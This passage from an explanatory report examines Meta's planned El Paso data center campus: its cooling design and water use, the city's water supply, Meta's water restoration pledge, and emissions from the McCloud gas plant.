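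The pledge gives El Paso's residents little protection they could enforce. It does not set Meta's electricity rate or replace the commission's authority over El Paso Electric. If the utility tried to pass Meta's costs on to other customers, the city would have to rely on the December order, the special rate and the settlement behind it.

State rules could be stronger. The city asked the commission to confirm that Governor Greg Abbott's June 2026 directive on data center costs applied outside the ERCOT grid, to create separate rules for utilities such as El Paso Electric, and to apply the governor's principles to El Paso Electric's pending cases.

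Such rules could require every large customer to provide a guarantee that covers its unrecovered costs, and require the utility to publish the amount. They could also define which shared lines and plants the customer is responsible for. Without such rules, the city will have to argue over those questions each time El Paso Electric asks to change Meta's rate or recover the cost of new equipment.

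## How the campus is cooled and how much water that takes

Meta plans to cool the campus with liquid that circulates in a closed loop, and to evaporate water outdoors only in hot weather. Its contract with El Paso Water allows the whole campus up to 2.5 million gallons a day, and a consultant expects it to use an average of 480,000 gallons a day. Removing 1 GW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 9.3 million gallons a day, so Meta will have to remove most of the heat without evaporating water, even on the hottest days. The projected average is low compared with most of Meta's other data centers, and state law bars El Paso Water from publishing the readings needed to check it.

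### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a campus drawing 1 GW has to get rid of about 1 GW of heat. Weller and Nichols (2026), in *Sustainable Data Centers*, modeled several ways of doing this in El Paso's climate. In their designs for liquid-cooled computers, the heat moves in three steps:

1. Liquid flows directly to the processors at 86°F and leaves about 18 degrees warmer. It carries away about 80% of the heat, and air removes the rest.
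2. A heat exchanger passes that heat to a second loop of water, which runs through the building. The two liquids never mix.
3. The heat reaches outdoor coolers, which release it to the air. On warm days a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, first raises the heat to a higher temperature so that it can escape into hot air.

A data center's water use depends largely on its outdoor cooling equipment. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over tubes of warm liquid. An open cooling tower exposes the water directly to the air, and some of it evaporates. A hybrid cooler runs dry in mild weather and uses evaporation in hot weather, either spraying water on the tubes or wetting the incoming air.

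Meta told the city council that the campus would use no water for most of the year, "with use only during the hottest conditions." That pattern best fits a hybrid cooler, although Meta has not named the equipment.

Evaporative cooling works well in El Paso because the air is dry. A dry cooler cannot cool liquid below the outdoor air temperature, but evaporation can bring it close to the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. On a 100°F afternoon with 15% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 66°F. The processors in the model need liquid at 86°F. An evaporative cooler could supply that on such an afternoon, but a dry cooler would need a chiller.

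### Why a closed loop still uses water

The El Paso campus will use both a closed loop that runs past the computers and outdoor evaporative cooling, which is limited to hot weather. The water that evaporates is separate from the loop, and the outdoor coolers need a fresh supply whenever they run wet. Mendoza-Moyers reports that Brad Davis, the Meta data center director, contrasted the closed loop with the evaporative cooling in older data centers.

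The coolers also need more water than they evaporate. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators periodically drain some of the salty water and replace it, a process called blowdown. Weller and Nichols assume that a third of the water supplied to evaporative coolers is drained this way. At that rate, the utility has to supply 3 gallons for every 2 that evaporate, and the remaining gallon goes to the sewer. Meta will need a permit from El Paso Water to discharge industrial wastewater.

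Project Jupiter, the larger data center project across the state line, gives an idea of how little water a closed loop needs by itself. Oracle's *The Facts About Project Jupiter Water Usage* (2026) puts the initial fill at about 11 million gallons, and maintenance at about 168,000 gallons a year for the data center and its power system together. The consultant's estimate for Meta's campus is about 175 million gallons a year, roughly 1,000 times Jupiter's maintenance use. Nearly all of the difference must come from evaporation and the resulting blowdown.

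### The electricity cost of saving water

Meta could avoid evaporating any water by using dry coolers and chillers, but the chillers would need a lot of power on hot afternoons, when the city's demand also peaks. If they had to remove all the heat from 900 MW of computers, and each megawatt of electricity moved 5 MW of heat, they would draw 180 MW, about 8% of El Paso Electric's 2020 demand record.

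The computers and chillers together would then need 1,080 MW. If the campus could draw only 1,000 MW, Meta would have to slow some of its computers, so it has a strong reason to use water in the hottest hours.

Dry cooling would also move some of the water use to power plants but still save water overall. At about 219 gallons per MWh, a rate for New Mexico's power supply, generating electricity for those chillers would take about 39,000 gallons an hour. Removing the same heat by evaporation would take about 350,000 gallons an hour, not counting blowdown.

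A warmer building loop would reduce the need for both water and chillers. Weller and Nichols keep theirs at about 75°F so that it can cool air as well as liquid. Outdoor air in El Paso is warmer than that for much of the year, so to go without water most of the time, Meta must either run a warmer loop or use chillers on many of the days when it uses no water. Meta has not published the loop's temperature, which would make it much easier to estimate how much extra electricity it uses to save water.

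### The evaporation limit and the contract maximum

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules of heat. A gigawatt is 1 billion joules per second, so removing that much heat by evaporation takes:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 = about 408 kilograms of water per second
- 408 × 86,400 seconds = about 35.3 million kilograms, or 35.3 million liters, per day
- 35.3 million liters ÷ 3.785 = about 9.3 million gallons per day

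With the blowdown rate in the Tetra Tech model, the coolers would need about 14 million gallons a day.

Meta's contract lets it use up to 2.5 million gallons of water a day across all phases of construction and operation, according to El Paso Water's *Meta Water Service Questions and Answers*. The contract dates from December 2023, when the announced investment was only $800 million, but El Paso Water's *EPWater Discusses Water Service to Meta* says the caps apply even if Meta adds phases. The trade publication VirtualBX reports that Meta is working with the utility to keep the full buildout within its existing agreements. The daily cap should therefore apply to the full 1 GW campus unless Meta and the utility sign a new contract.

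If the full daily allowance of 2.5 million gallons evaporated, it would remove about 27% of the campus's heat over a day. That share falls to about 18% if some of the water is drained to limit mineral buildup, a process called blowdown. The rest of the heat would have to leave in warm air. Meta could save the water for the hottest hours, but the allowance would cover only about six hours of fully evaporative cooling a day, or four with blowdown. El Paso Water says Meta changed the campus's design to meet the utility's terms.

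Mendoza-Moyers reports that the contract also limits average use to 750,000 gallons a day at first, rising to 1.5 million when the campus is complete. Davis expected actual use to be "far less." The consultant's average of 480,000 gallons is about a third of the final limit.

### Two golf courses

Meta projects that in a typical year the campus will consume less water than two typical golf courses in the Southwest. It gave no figure in gallons, and a course's water use varies widely with its size and climate. For example, a course that put 4 feet of water a year on 100 acres of grass would use 400 acre-feet, or about 130 million gallons. Two such courses would use about 261 million gallons a year, an average of about 714,000 a day.

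The consultant's projection of 175 million gallons fits Meta's description if each course uses at least 88 million gallons, or about 2.7 feet of water over 100 acres. That is plausible for grass in a desert, so the two projections are compatible.

But the two figures may not measure the same thing. Meta's projection is for consumption, which leaves out water returned to the sewer, while El Paso Water's figure appears to cover all the water it delivers. Meta's data centers consumed about 72% of the water they withdrew in 2024. At that ratio, the campus would consume about 126 million of the 175 million gallons delivered, which would fit more easily within the golf-course projection.

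Golf courses are also an imperfect comparison because many can use treated wastewater. Meta's contract is for drinking water.

### Peak days and yearly totals

The published figures sound very different partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Gallons a day | Gallons over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 1 GW wholly by evaporation | 9.3 million | 3.4 billion |
| Contract's daily maximum | 2.5 million | 913 million, if used every day |
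| Contract's average limit, full campus | 1.5 million | 548 million |
| Two golf courses, as illustrated above | 714,000 | 261 million |
| Consultant's projection | 480,000 | 175 million |

Water use would peak in summer above the projected average of 480,000 gallons a day. If the campus used no cooling water on most days of the year, it would use its annual 175 million gallons on fewer than 183 days. It would then use an average of at least 960,000 gallons on each of those days, twice the projected figure. If it used cooling water on only 100 days, the average would be 1.75 million gallons.

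Multiplying the contract maximum of 2.5 million gallons a day by 365 greatly overstates how much water Meta is likely to use in a year. John Balliew, El Paso Water's chief executive, told the council that Meta would reach the maximum only if the temperature hit 117°F, which El Paso has never recorded (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso Water reassures public on Meta data center's water usage*).

Pipes, pumps and tanks have to meet peak demand on the hottest days, when other customers also use the most water. In its 2006 plan for the area, the utility assumed 2.3 million gallons a day for ordinary housing, or 3.7 million for denser housing and businesses. Meta's maximum falls between the two, so the local network should be able to handle it.

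The yearly total matters more for the water supply, because El Paso gets most of its water from wells. The projected 175 million gallons is about 0.4% of the 40 billion gallons El Paso Water delivers each year, and the contract's average limit would allow about 1.4%. Balliew compared Meta's expected use with that of hospitals, golf courses and the Marathon refinery, but the refinery bought an average of 1.1 million gallons a day in 2024, more than twice Meta's projection.

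Balliew also said nobody would complain if a housing development used the same amount. But homes return much of their indoor water to the sewer, and the utility can treat and reuse it, whereas evaporated water is lost to the local system.

Council member Josh Acevedo doubted that current projections fully account for climate change and drought. Hotter summers would require more evaporation. The contract's published terms do not hold Meta to 480,000 gallons, and its average use could triple before it reached the limit.

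### What Meta's other data centers use

Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives water withdrawal and electricity use for each data center the company owned and operated in 2024. Dividing one by the other allows a comparison with El Paso:

| Data center | Water in 2024 | Gallons per MWh | Daily average at El Paso's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth, Texas | 82 million gallons | 74 | 1.6 million gallons |
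| Los Lunas, New Mexico | 67 million gallons | 58 | 1.3 million gallons |
| Prineville, Oregon | 87 million gallons | 50 | 1.1 million gallons |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | 35 million gallons | 31 | 680,000 gallons |
| El Paso, projected | 175 million gallons | 22 | 480,000 gallons |

The last column assumes 1 GW with a 90% load factor. At Fort Worth's rate of water use, the El Paso campus would slightly exceed its average limit of 1.5 million gallons a day.

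None of these sites closely matches El Paso. Fort Worth's air is more humid, which makes evaporation less effective, while Prineville and Eagle Mountain are cooler. Los Lunas is the nearest, but it also has milder summers and a different cooling system, in which Meta says it reuses water many times before discharging it. El Paso's hotter weather should raise its water use, although the new design should lower it. Meta's data center in Forest City, North Carolina, used only about 8 gallons per MWh, so 22 gallons per MWh is possible, at least in a milder climate.

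The projection also depends on the campus size the consultant assumed, which El Paso Water does not give. If the 480,000 gallons were for a 440 MW campus, the rate would be about 50 gallons per MWh, the same as Prineville's. The full gigawatt would then need about 1.1 million gallons a day, which is within the contract's limits but more than twice what the public has been told to expect.

New Mexico's records offer an outside check on Meta's reported water use at Los Lunas. *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026) puts average use there at 213.4 acre-feet a year, or about 70 million gallons, while Meta's figures for 2020 to 2024 average about 52 million. The gap does not prove that either is wrong, because the state's chart covers 2018 to 2025 and Meta leaves out water used in construction.

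### Water for construction and electricity

Construction can take a lot of water, for uses such as controlling dust and compacting soil. In 2024, Meta withdrew 1,019 megaliters (269 million gallons) to build data centers, about a quarter as much as it withdrew to run them. In El Paso, Meta has arranged to use treated wastewater for construction work that does not need drinking water, but it has not published the amount.

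The McCloud gas plant should add little to the campus's water use because its generators run without water. Verónica Carbajal, an organizer with the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition, told Inside Climate News she was concerned about the plant's water use. That concern applies more to El Paso Electric's existing plants, which are already among the city's biggest water users and will supply the campus's first 220 MW.

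*Thirsty Data* (Cook and Kinney, 2026) estimates that power plants use about 350 million gallons a year to supply New Mexico's data centers with 1.6 million MWh, or 219 gallons per MWh, the rate used above. At that rate, generating power for Meta's first 220 MW would take about 380 million gallons a year, more than twice the projected cooling water for the entire campus. The newer power plants in one *Thirsty Data* scenario would use about 67 million. El Paso Electric's mix of plants is different, and some of the water would evaporate outside El Paso, so these figures show only the likely scale.

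Local figures for El Paso Electric's water use seem to conflict. Mendoza-Moyers reports that the utility used an average of 19 million gallons a day in 2024, which would be about 17% of El Paso Water's deliveries. But El Paso Water says its very large users together account for about 3% of demand. The 19 million gallons may include treated wastewater, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

Meta estimates that generating the electricity it bought in 2024 consumed 72,207 megaliters of water, about 24 times what its data centers consumed directly. It then subtracts 67,132 megaliters as "avoided" because of its renewable energy contracts. This subtraction has the same weakness as annual energy matching, in that the water savings may be far from El Paso.

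### How to check the projection

El Paso Water will meter the campus, and it says the meters and other controls will physically limit deliveries to the contract maximum. But Texas law prohibits the utility from publishing an individual customer's use, so residents will depend on Meta for the figures. Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported in *Data centers use lots of water and power* that state officials do not know exactly how much water data centers use either.

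Meta has promised to publish the campus's water use each year. *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025) makes the same commitment for all of Meta's operational data centers. Meta describes its water data as independently verified, although the accounting firm Ernst & Young gave selected 2024 figures only "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit.

The BlackRock venture complicates that promise because Meta will be a tenant. Meta's index lists owned data centers separately but combines leased ones into a single total. Unless Meta makes an exception for El Paso, the campus's water use could be reported only as part of that total.

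A yearly total for the site would still not be enough to test the projection. Suppose the campus used 175 million gallons in a year when it ran at 440 MW. Meta would appear to have met its target, but at the same rate the full gigawatt would use about 398 million gallons. A useful report would include:

- water delivered each month and on the highest day, with drinking water and treated wastewater listed separately
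- water sent to the outdoor coolers and water returned to the sewer, which together show how much evaporated
- electricity used by the computers and by the cooling equipment, at least monthly and during the hottest hours

These figures, combined with local weather records, would show whether low water use came from an efficient design, a mild summer, half-empty buildings or chillers running harder.

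Water figures also need consistent definitions. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compares 13 data center operators and finds that some base their figures on withdrawal and others on consumption, while the basis for the rest is unknown.

Others have asked for more than an annual report. Rep. Escobar's office (2026) called in a May letter for real-time reporting to the community and full disclosure of data centers' water use. Cook and Kinney recommend that data centers report expected and actual use of water and electricity, and that states ban confidentiality agreements that hide those figures.

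Before the campus opens, Meta could release the consultant's study behind the 480,000-gallon figure, including the campus size, loop temperature and weather it assumed. A city ordinance also requires Meta to submit a water conservation plan, which El Paso Water had not received as of July 2026.

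## El Paso's water supply and Meta's agreement to draw on it

El Paso Water delivers about 110 million gallons a day, mostly from two aquifers and the Rio Grande. The campus's projected average of 480,000 gallons a day would be about 0.4% of that, and its contract maximum of 2.5 million gallons a day about 2.3%. Meta will pay the standard rate for very large users and follow the same drought rules as other customers. It has pledged to restore twice as much water as the campus consumes. The four projects it has announced could meet that pledge only if the campus consumed no more than about 89 million gallons a year, and it will probably consume more.

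### Where the city's water comes from

El Paso gets about 55% of its water from the Hueco Bolson and the Mesilla Bolson, two aquifers made up of underground layers of sand and gravel that hold water, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Hueco, the main source, lies east of the Franklin Mountains, as does the campus, and the Mesilla lies to the west. Little rain falls in the desert to refill either aquifer, so heavy pumping uses up water that took a very long time to collect.

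The Rio Grande supplies most of the rest. Its water starts as snow in Colorado and New Mexico and collects in New Mexico's Elephant Butte Reservoir, which releases it downstream for the irrigation season. The river provided 31% of the city's supply in 2023 and 44% in 2024, according to El Paso Matters (2025).

El Paso Water also removes salt from groundwater that is too brackish to drink. The Kay Bailey Hutchison plant, which the utility owns jointly with the Army, had a capacity of 27.5 million gallons a day, and an expansion planned for 2026 would raise it to 33.5 million (El Paso Water's *Building a Reliable Water Future for El Paso*). Desalination makes more groundwater usable but does not refill the aquifer.

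The city's fourth source is reclaimed water, which is wastewater treated well enough for uses such as irrigation. The utility is building a plant, the Pure Water Center, that will purify wastewater further until it is drinkable. The utility expects to finish the plant in late 2028, the year Meta plans to open the first part of the campus.

### A dry year on the Rio Grande

The river's share of El Paso's water supply differed by 13 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. On deliveries of 40 billion gallons a year, that is about 5.2 billion gallons, or 30 times the campus's projected annual use.

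The next dry year is likely to be 2027. In July 2026, El Paso Water expected the season's remaining releases to leave the reservoir at 1.5% of capacity, according to the El Paso Public Service Board's *Minutes* (2026). The board, which governs the utility, heard that the city's river allocation in 2027 would be about as small as in 2013, with a much shorter irrigation season.

El Paso Water will make up the difference mainly by pumping more groundwater. If the river's share fell to 10%, for example, the utility would need about 23 million gallons a day more from other sources than in 2023. The board let managers hire contractors without competitive bidding to drill wells, repair old ones and increase the desalination plant's output before the next summer's peak.

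The campus is due to open in 2028, so it will not need much cooling water in 2027. But if a later drought is as severe, the campus's peak summer water use will matter more than its yearly total, because the river will supply little water and wells will have to meet most of the city's peak demand.

### Whether there is enough

El Paso Water's chief executive, John Balliew, answered "absolutely" when asked whether the city had enough water for the next 50 years, according to Water News Network's *‘Absolutely’: El Paso Water CEO Says City Has Enough Water*. The utility says its 50-year plan accounts for drought, climate change and new industry, and that Meta's projected use fits within the plan.

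The new supplies support that view. The desalination expansion would add 6 million gallons a day of capacity, more than twice Meta's contract maximum. El Paso Water also plans to buy drinking water that a private company will recover from the plant's leftover brine. These purchases would total about 1.1 billion gallons a year, or an average of about 3 million gallons a day, six times Meta's projected use.

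Critics question how much of this water is spare. An Army document rates El Paso's water risk as "extremely high," The Texas Tribune reports. In Celaya Solutions' *El Paso Data Center Public Comment Packet*, a campaigner asks which supply figure the city used to conclude that there was enough water for data centers, and where the public can read it. The packet puts the regional surplus, meaning the supply that existing customers don't already use, at 8.71 million gallons a day, but this figure needs confirmation from a better source. If the figure is right, Meta's projected average would take about 6% of the surplus, and the contract's average limit of 1.5 million gallons a day would take about 17%.

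El Paso Water has the stronger case on volume, because one customer using 0.4% of deliveries will not determine whether the city runs short. Several large customers arriving together could make a noticeable difference, though. The cost of new water is a more immediate concern. El Paso Matters reports that average household water bills rose by more than $18 a month over three years, largely because the utility spent heavily on new sources to make up for an unreliable river.

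### What Meta pays for water and pipes

Meta will pay the rate that El Paso Water's board has approved for all very large users, with no discount. The utility has about 10 to 12 other customers in this class and expects Meta to rank about 11th by water use.

Charging Meta the same rate as other customers is fair if that rate covers the cost of its water. New sources often cost more than old ones, so a rate based on average costs can leave other customers paying part of the difference. El Paso Water expects to pay about $5.2 million a year for 1.1 billion gallons recovered from brine, according to its *First Amended and Restated Brine Water Treatment Services and Sales Agreement* (2026). That is about $4.73 per 1,000 gallons, excluding delivery. At that price, Meta's projected 175 million gallons a year would cost the utility about $828,000. If Meta's rate recovered only $3 per 1,000 gallons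 for supply, other customers would cover the remaining $300,000 or so a year.

The campus's uneven demand creates a similar problem because El Paso Water must be able to deliver up to 2.5 million gallons on the hottest day, five times the projected average. If Meta pays mainly by the gallon, it will contribute little on mild days toward the pumps and pipes needed for its peak demand. In May 2026, Rep. Veronica Escobar asked the board for a separate data center rate that would charge for peak capacity and require money up front, according to her office.

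El Paso Water says it built many of the pipes, tanks and pumps in Northeast El Paso more than a decade ago in anticipation of growth. It also says existing customers are not the only ones who pay for such infrastructure. Impact fees, which developers pay toward the cost of serving new buildings, cover part of it. A large new customer can help existing ones by sharing the cost of a network that has spare capacity.

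The city waived most of its fees for the campus but kept the water and wastewater impact fees. Under the City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement*, Meta must pay them if the council has properly adopted them and they are "generally applicable on a City-wide basis." Meta might therefore argue that it does not owe a fee that applies only in parts of the city.

Meta told the city council that its agreements with El Paso Water require it to pay the full cost of serving the campus. Under a separate water and wastewater agreement, the utility provides service and "certain infrastructure" for the project. Neither the utility's public answers nor Meta's letter gives the cost of that infrastructure or the amount Meta paid toward it, so readers can't use them to verify Meta's claim.

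### Whether El Paso Water can cut supply in a drought

El Paso Water says Meta is subject to the same drought restrictions, conservation requirements and emergency measures as its other customers. The utility's published terms do not give homes priority over the campus or set a level of shortage at which Meta must stop evaporating water.

Water restrictions can affect customers differently even when the same rules apply to everyone. A ban on watering lawns, for example, would affect many households but not a data center's cooling. Escobar asked the board to give residents and existing businesses priority over data centers during droughts.

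Texas law might not allow such a rule. El Paso Water says the law requires it to give continuous and adequate service within its territory and to treat similar customers alike. To restrict data centers first, the utility would probably need to show that they differ from other industrial users. In July 2026, the board instead added data centers to its definition of industrial customers.

Meta could replace some of the campus's water use with electricity by running chillers, if it had installed enough of them, whereas households have fewer substitutes for water. A drought limit written specifically for the campus could make use of this difference. El Paso Water and El Paso Electric would have to plan the limit together, because the chillers would add to the city's peak power demand.

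### Reclaimed water for cooling

Meta's contract with El Paso Water covers drinking water, and the terms the utility has published do not require Meta to cool the campus with reclaimed water. The only use Meta has reported for treated wastewater is construction.

Reclaimed water would spare the drinking supply, but it can contain more salt, so the coolers might have to drain and replace their water more often. Meta or the utility would also need to pay for a pipe and any extra treatment. If El Paso Water could otherwise have purified that water for drinking or stored it underground, evaporating it at the campus would still reduce the city's future supply.

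State rules could change this. In August 2026, Meta agreed to follow Governor Greg Abbott's data center standards, which include water reuse and disclosure of water sources (Gallegos, 2026, *Meta to comply with Gov. Abbott's Texas data center standards*). "Reuse" might mean cooling with the city's wastewater, but Meta could argue that its closed loop qualifies. The city said that its agreement with Wurldwide had not changed and that the project would have to comply with any binding state requirements.

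### If the campus grows

The agreement sets three tiers, which the City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page lists with the number of homes that would use the same amount:

| Tier | Average limit, gallons a day | Daily maximum, gallons | Homes equivalent to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100,000 | 300,000 | About 500 |
| II | 750,000 | 1 million | About 3,700 |
| III | 1.5 million | 2.5 million | About 7,400 |

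The projected average of 480,000 gallons is nearly five times the first tier's limit but well within the second's. Water use on a hot day could still exceed the second tier's limit of 1 million gallons a day and move the campus into the third. The city does not say what Meta must build or pay to move up a tier.

Council member Josh Acevedo objected that Meta can change the project's size and scope "with almost zero oversight by the city." His objection applies less to water than to the buildings, because the contract's water limits hold even if Meta adds phases.

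If Meta wanted more water than the third tier allows, El Paso Water would have to decide whether it had the infrastructure and water to provide it. The utility says its legal duty to serve depends on both, which gives it some grounds to refuse.

### Testing the 200% pledge

Meta says it will restore 200% of the water the campus consumes to local watersheds, the areas that drain into the same rivers. In its June 2026 letter to the council, Meta listed four projects:

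| Project | What Meta is funding | Expected benefit, gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arable | Sensors to guide irrigation on up to 2,346 acres of cotton, alfalfa and corn | 105.1 million |
| N-Drip | Drip irrigation for about 160 acres of pecans | 71.4 million |
| Tierra de Oro | First running water for 28 homesites | 0.97 million |
| Colonias Water Project | Running water for other border communities | 0.43 million |

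The projects total 177.9 million gallons a year. Since Meta has promised to restore 2 gallons for every gallon consumed, they cover at most about 89 million gallons of annual consumption.

The pledge applies only to the water the campus consumes. If that is about 126 million of the projected 175 million gallons a year, in line with Meta's other data centers, Meta will have to restore 252 million gallons a year. The four projects would fall short of that by about 74 million.

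| Water consumed in a year | Restoration needed | Shortfall after the four projects |
|---|---|---|
| 89 million gallons | 178 million | None |
| 126 million, the estimate above | 252 million | 74 million |
| 175 million, if all the projected water evaporated | 350 million | 172 million |
| 395 million, at the contract's average limit | 790 million | 612 million |

Even if every project works as planned, Meta's current list would restore about 141% of the campus's likely water consumption, short of the promised 200%. Meta has not broken its promise, because the campus is not yet operating and Meta can add projects. Closing the gap of 74 million gallons a year would be a small addition to the 2.9 to 3.4 billion gallons a year that Meta expects its restoration projects across all regions to return once complete.

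### How a saving on a farm is calculated

The usual method compares water use after a project with estimated use without it. For irrigation, the annual benefit is the saving per acre times the number of acres. Meta did not show its calculations in the letter, but dividing its totals by the acreage gives a rough check.

Arable's sensors measure field conditions so that farmers can decide when and how much to irrigate. The expected saving is about 44,800 gallons per acre, or 1.65 inches of water. If the fields normally receive 4 feet of water a year, the saving is only 3.4%. It will be hard to verify, because irrigation could vary by more than that between a wet summer and a dry one. A reliable estimate would compare the fields with similar ones that had no sensors.

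The N-Drip project depends on a much larger saving, about 1.4 feet of water per acre. Its system uses gravity to feed water slowly to the soil instead of flooding the orchard. Meta says a pilot on the Colorado River Indian Reservation in Arizona cut water use by 30% to 52%. Cuts of that size would produce the El Paso saving if the pecan orchards had been receiving 2.6 to 4.6 feet a year, which is plausible.

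However, Meta describes the pecan saving as a reduction in consumptive use, the water that evaporates or passes through the trees into the air. Drip irrigation can reduce evaporation from wet soil, but the trees still need water to grow. If an orchard consumes 4 feet of water a year, the saving Meta expects is about a third of that. A reduction that large is more likely in the water applied to the field than in the water consumed.

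The two household projects supply water rather than save it. Tierra de Oro's 0.97 million gallons works out to about 95 gallons a day for each of the 28 homesites, so the figure is probably the amount the residents will receive. According to Escobar's letter, 1,878 people still have no running water in El Paso County's colonias, which are settlements, often outside city limits, that may lack basic services. Bringing them water is valuable, but it adds to demand. The two projects make up less than 1% of the total, so leaving them out barely changes the result.

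### Why the saved water may not reach the city's wells

When a farmer floods a field, some of the water evaporates or goes into the crop, and some seeps down to the aquifer or drains back to the river. Other people can use the water that returns.

Suppose a farmer applies 100 gallons of water, of which 70 are lost to evaporation or through the crop and 30 return to the aquifer. With better timing, the farmer applies only 90 gallons, but the same 70 are lost and 20 return. The basin as a whole gains no water, because the farmer withdraws 10 fewer gallons and 10 fewer return to the aquifer. The farmer may still save on pumping and wash less salt into the groundwater.

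Meta reports the Arable benefit as a reduction in withdrawals, but its pledge covers the water the campus consumes. If half of the Arable saving would have returned to the aquifer or river anyway, the four projects would restore about 125 million gallons a year. That would meet the pledge only if the campus consumed no more than about 63 million gallons a year.

Part of the N-Drip project is in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and groundwater saved in the Mesilla basin stays on the other side of the Franklin Mountains from the city's Hueco wells. River water that one farm doesn't use may go to another farm or stay in the reservoir for other users downstream. Farmers might also use the saved water to irrigate more land or grow thirstier crops unless their agreements prevent it.

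Meta argues that the sensors will support the city's water supply and that pumping less groundwater for the pecans could improve the river's flow. Both benefits are possible because farms and the city share the basin's water. To show that El Paso's own supply benefits, Meta would need to identify the fields, their water source and what happens to the water the fields no longer use.

Oracle is also funding Arable to save about 21 million gallons a year in the same river basin for Project Jupiter. A public list of fields would let outsiders check whether Meta and Oracle were both counting savings from the same land.

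Meta could avoid much of this uncertainty by paying for new water in El Paso's own system. At the utility's expected price for water recovered from brine, 252 million gallons a year would cost about $1.2 million annually. Meta would have to pay for water beyond what El Paso Water already planned to buy. New equipment could raise the price, but the cost would still be small for a $14 billion campus.

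### Ten years of savings for a longer-lived campus

Meta expects the benefits of all four projects to last ten years. A time limit on the savings it claims makes sense because equipment wears out, support for farmers may end, and some farmers might have adopted the same technology later without Meta's money.

The campus could run much longer than the four projects, which last ten years. Meta's lease options extend for up to 20 years, and its tax agreement with the city lasts 35. If Meta consumed 126 million gallons a year for 20 years, it would have to restore about 5 billion gallons. The four projects would provide about 1.8 billion, or 35% of that. If their benefits began before the campus opened in 2028, some could expire before 2038, when a fully extended lease would still have ten years left.

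Meta would have to renew these projects or fund new ones to keep its pledge. El Paso Water says the projects are separate from its service agreement and that Meta chooses, funds and manages them. The utility therefore cannot use that agreement to make Meta replace a project that ends or saves less than expected.

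## Air pollution, climate targets and the region's other data centers

At its expected load, the McCloud plant would emit about 1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, adding roughly 40% to the emissions from El Paso Electric's existing supply. Its effect on the city's smog depends on how well the operator cleans the exhaust, and the state's limits are unclear. Two larger projects nearby, Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a proposed complex at Fort Bliss, could together emit about 18 times as much carbon dioxide as McCloud, and no single regulator reviews all three.

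### What the engines emit

Burning natural gas produces mainly carbon dioxide and water vapor. The heat also makes some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. Incomplete burning leaves carbon monoxide, formaldehyde (which can cause cancer) and fine particles.

Catalysts can remove much of this pollution, but not the carbon dioxide. Some gas engines use a three-way catalyst like the one in a car, while others inject ammonia or urea into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. McCloud's operator will have to keep the controls working on 813 engines, where a single failed catalyst would add little pollution but be easy to miss.

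McCloud's nitrogen oxide emissions depend heavily on its pollution controls. It should generate about 1.73 million MWh a year while it serves Meta's second block of load. At 0.07 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh, California's strict standard for small generators, it would emit about 61 tons a year. At roughly 3 pounds per MWh, about what federal rules allow for new engines of this size, it would emit about 2,600 tons.

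McCloud is probably much closer to the lower figure. Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026) report in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* that, according to filings with state regulators, the Meta project is expected to release relatively low levels of such pollutants. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told them that even a small increase can harm communities near the sites and downwind.

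EnergyCapital reports that ERock's chief executive has called McCloud a "low-emissions" asset. That description may be fair for nitrogen oxides, but not for carbon dioxide, because small engines burn more gas per MWh than the best turbines.

### Ozone in the El Paso valley

Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and can trigger asthma. It forms in the air rather than coming directly from engines. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to make ozone. The leftover nitric oxide would normally destroy that ozone, but fumes from fuel, solvents and some vegetation help turn it back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone builds up.

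Inside Climate News reports that El Paso consistently ranks among the country's worst cities for ozone. El Paso has plenty of sunlight and many sources of the other ingredients of ozone. It shares a valley with Ciudad Juárez, a larger city across the border in Mexico, and the mountains and still air can trap pollution from both. Trucks and cars idle at the border crossings, and the Marathon refinery adds to local pollution, according to a photo caption in Pskowski's report.

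Nitric oxide destroys ozone, so cutting nitrogen oxide emissions can raise ozone levels near the source. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's rule *Permits for Grandfathered and Electing Electric Generating Facilities in El Paso County* therefore excuses certain older power plants from nitrogen oxide requirements if state or federal regulators find that the cuts would increase the county's ozone. The rule does not show that a new plant would improve the air, because nitrogen oxides that suppress ozone near the engines can still produce it farther downwind, where more people may live.

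### El Paso's standing under the federal limit

The federal ozone limit is 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. To decide whether an area meets it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averages the fourth-highest daily readings from three years. Readings of 69, 71 and 73 would average 71, which would violate the limit.

The EPA first classified El Paso County as meeting the limit, then reclassified it as violating the limit in 2021. A federal appeals court set aside that change in 2023, which restored the original classification. The EPA has classified the adjoining Sunland Park area of New Mexico as violating the same limit since 2018. It is unclear whether the agency has changed either classification recently.

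The classification affects what a new power plant must do. In an area with the mildest level of violation, a plant able to emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs the strictest available controls and must offset its emissions by paying for larger cuts elsewhere. In an area that meets the limit, an engine plant usually faces a major federal review only at 250 tons and does not have to offset its emissions. A plant emitting 150 tons could therefore face much stricter requirements in Sunland Park than across the state line in El Paso, even though the air is the same.

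### The plant's air permit

McCloud has a certificate from the Public Utility Commission but also needs an air permit from TCEQ. It is unclear whether TCEQ has issued the permit, how many tons of each pollutant it allows, or how many hours the engines may run. Texas generally requires a permit before a company builds a source of air pollution, so ERock's report that construction had begun by mid-2026 may mean that TCEQ had already issued the permit, or that the work did not need one.

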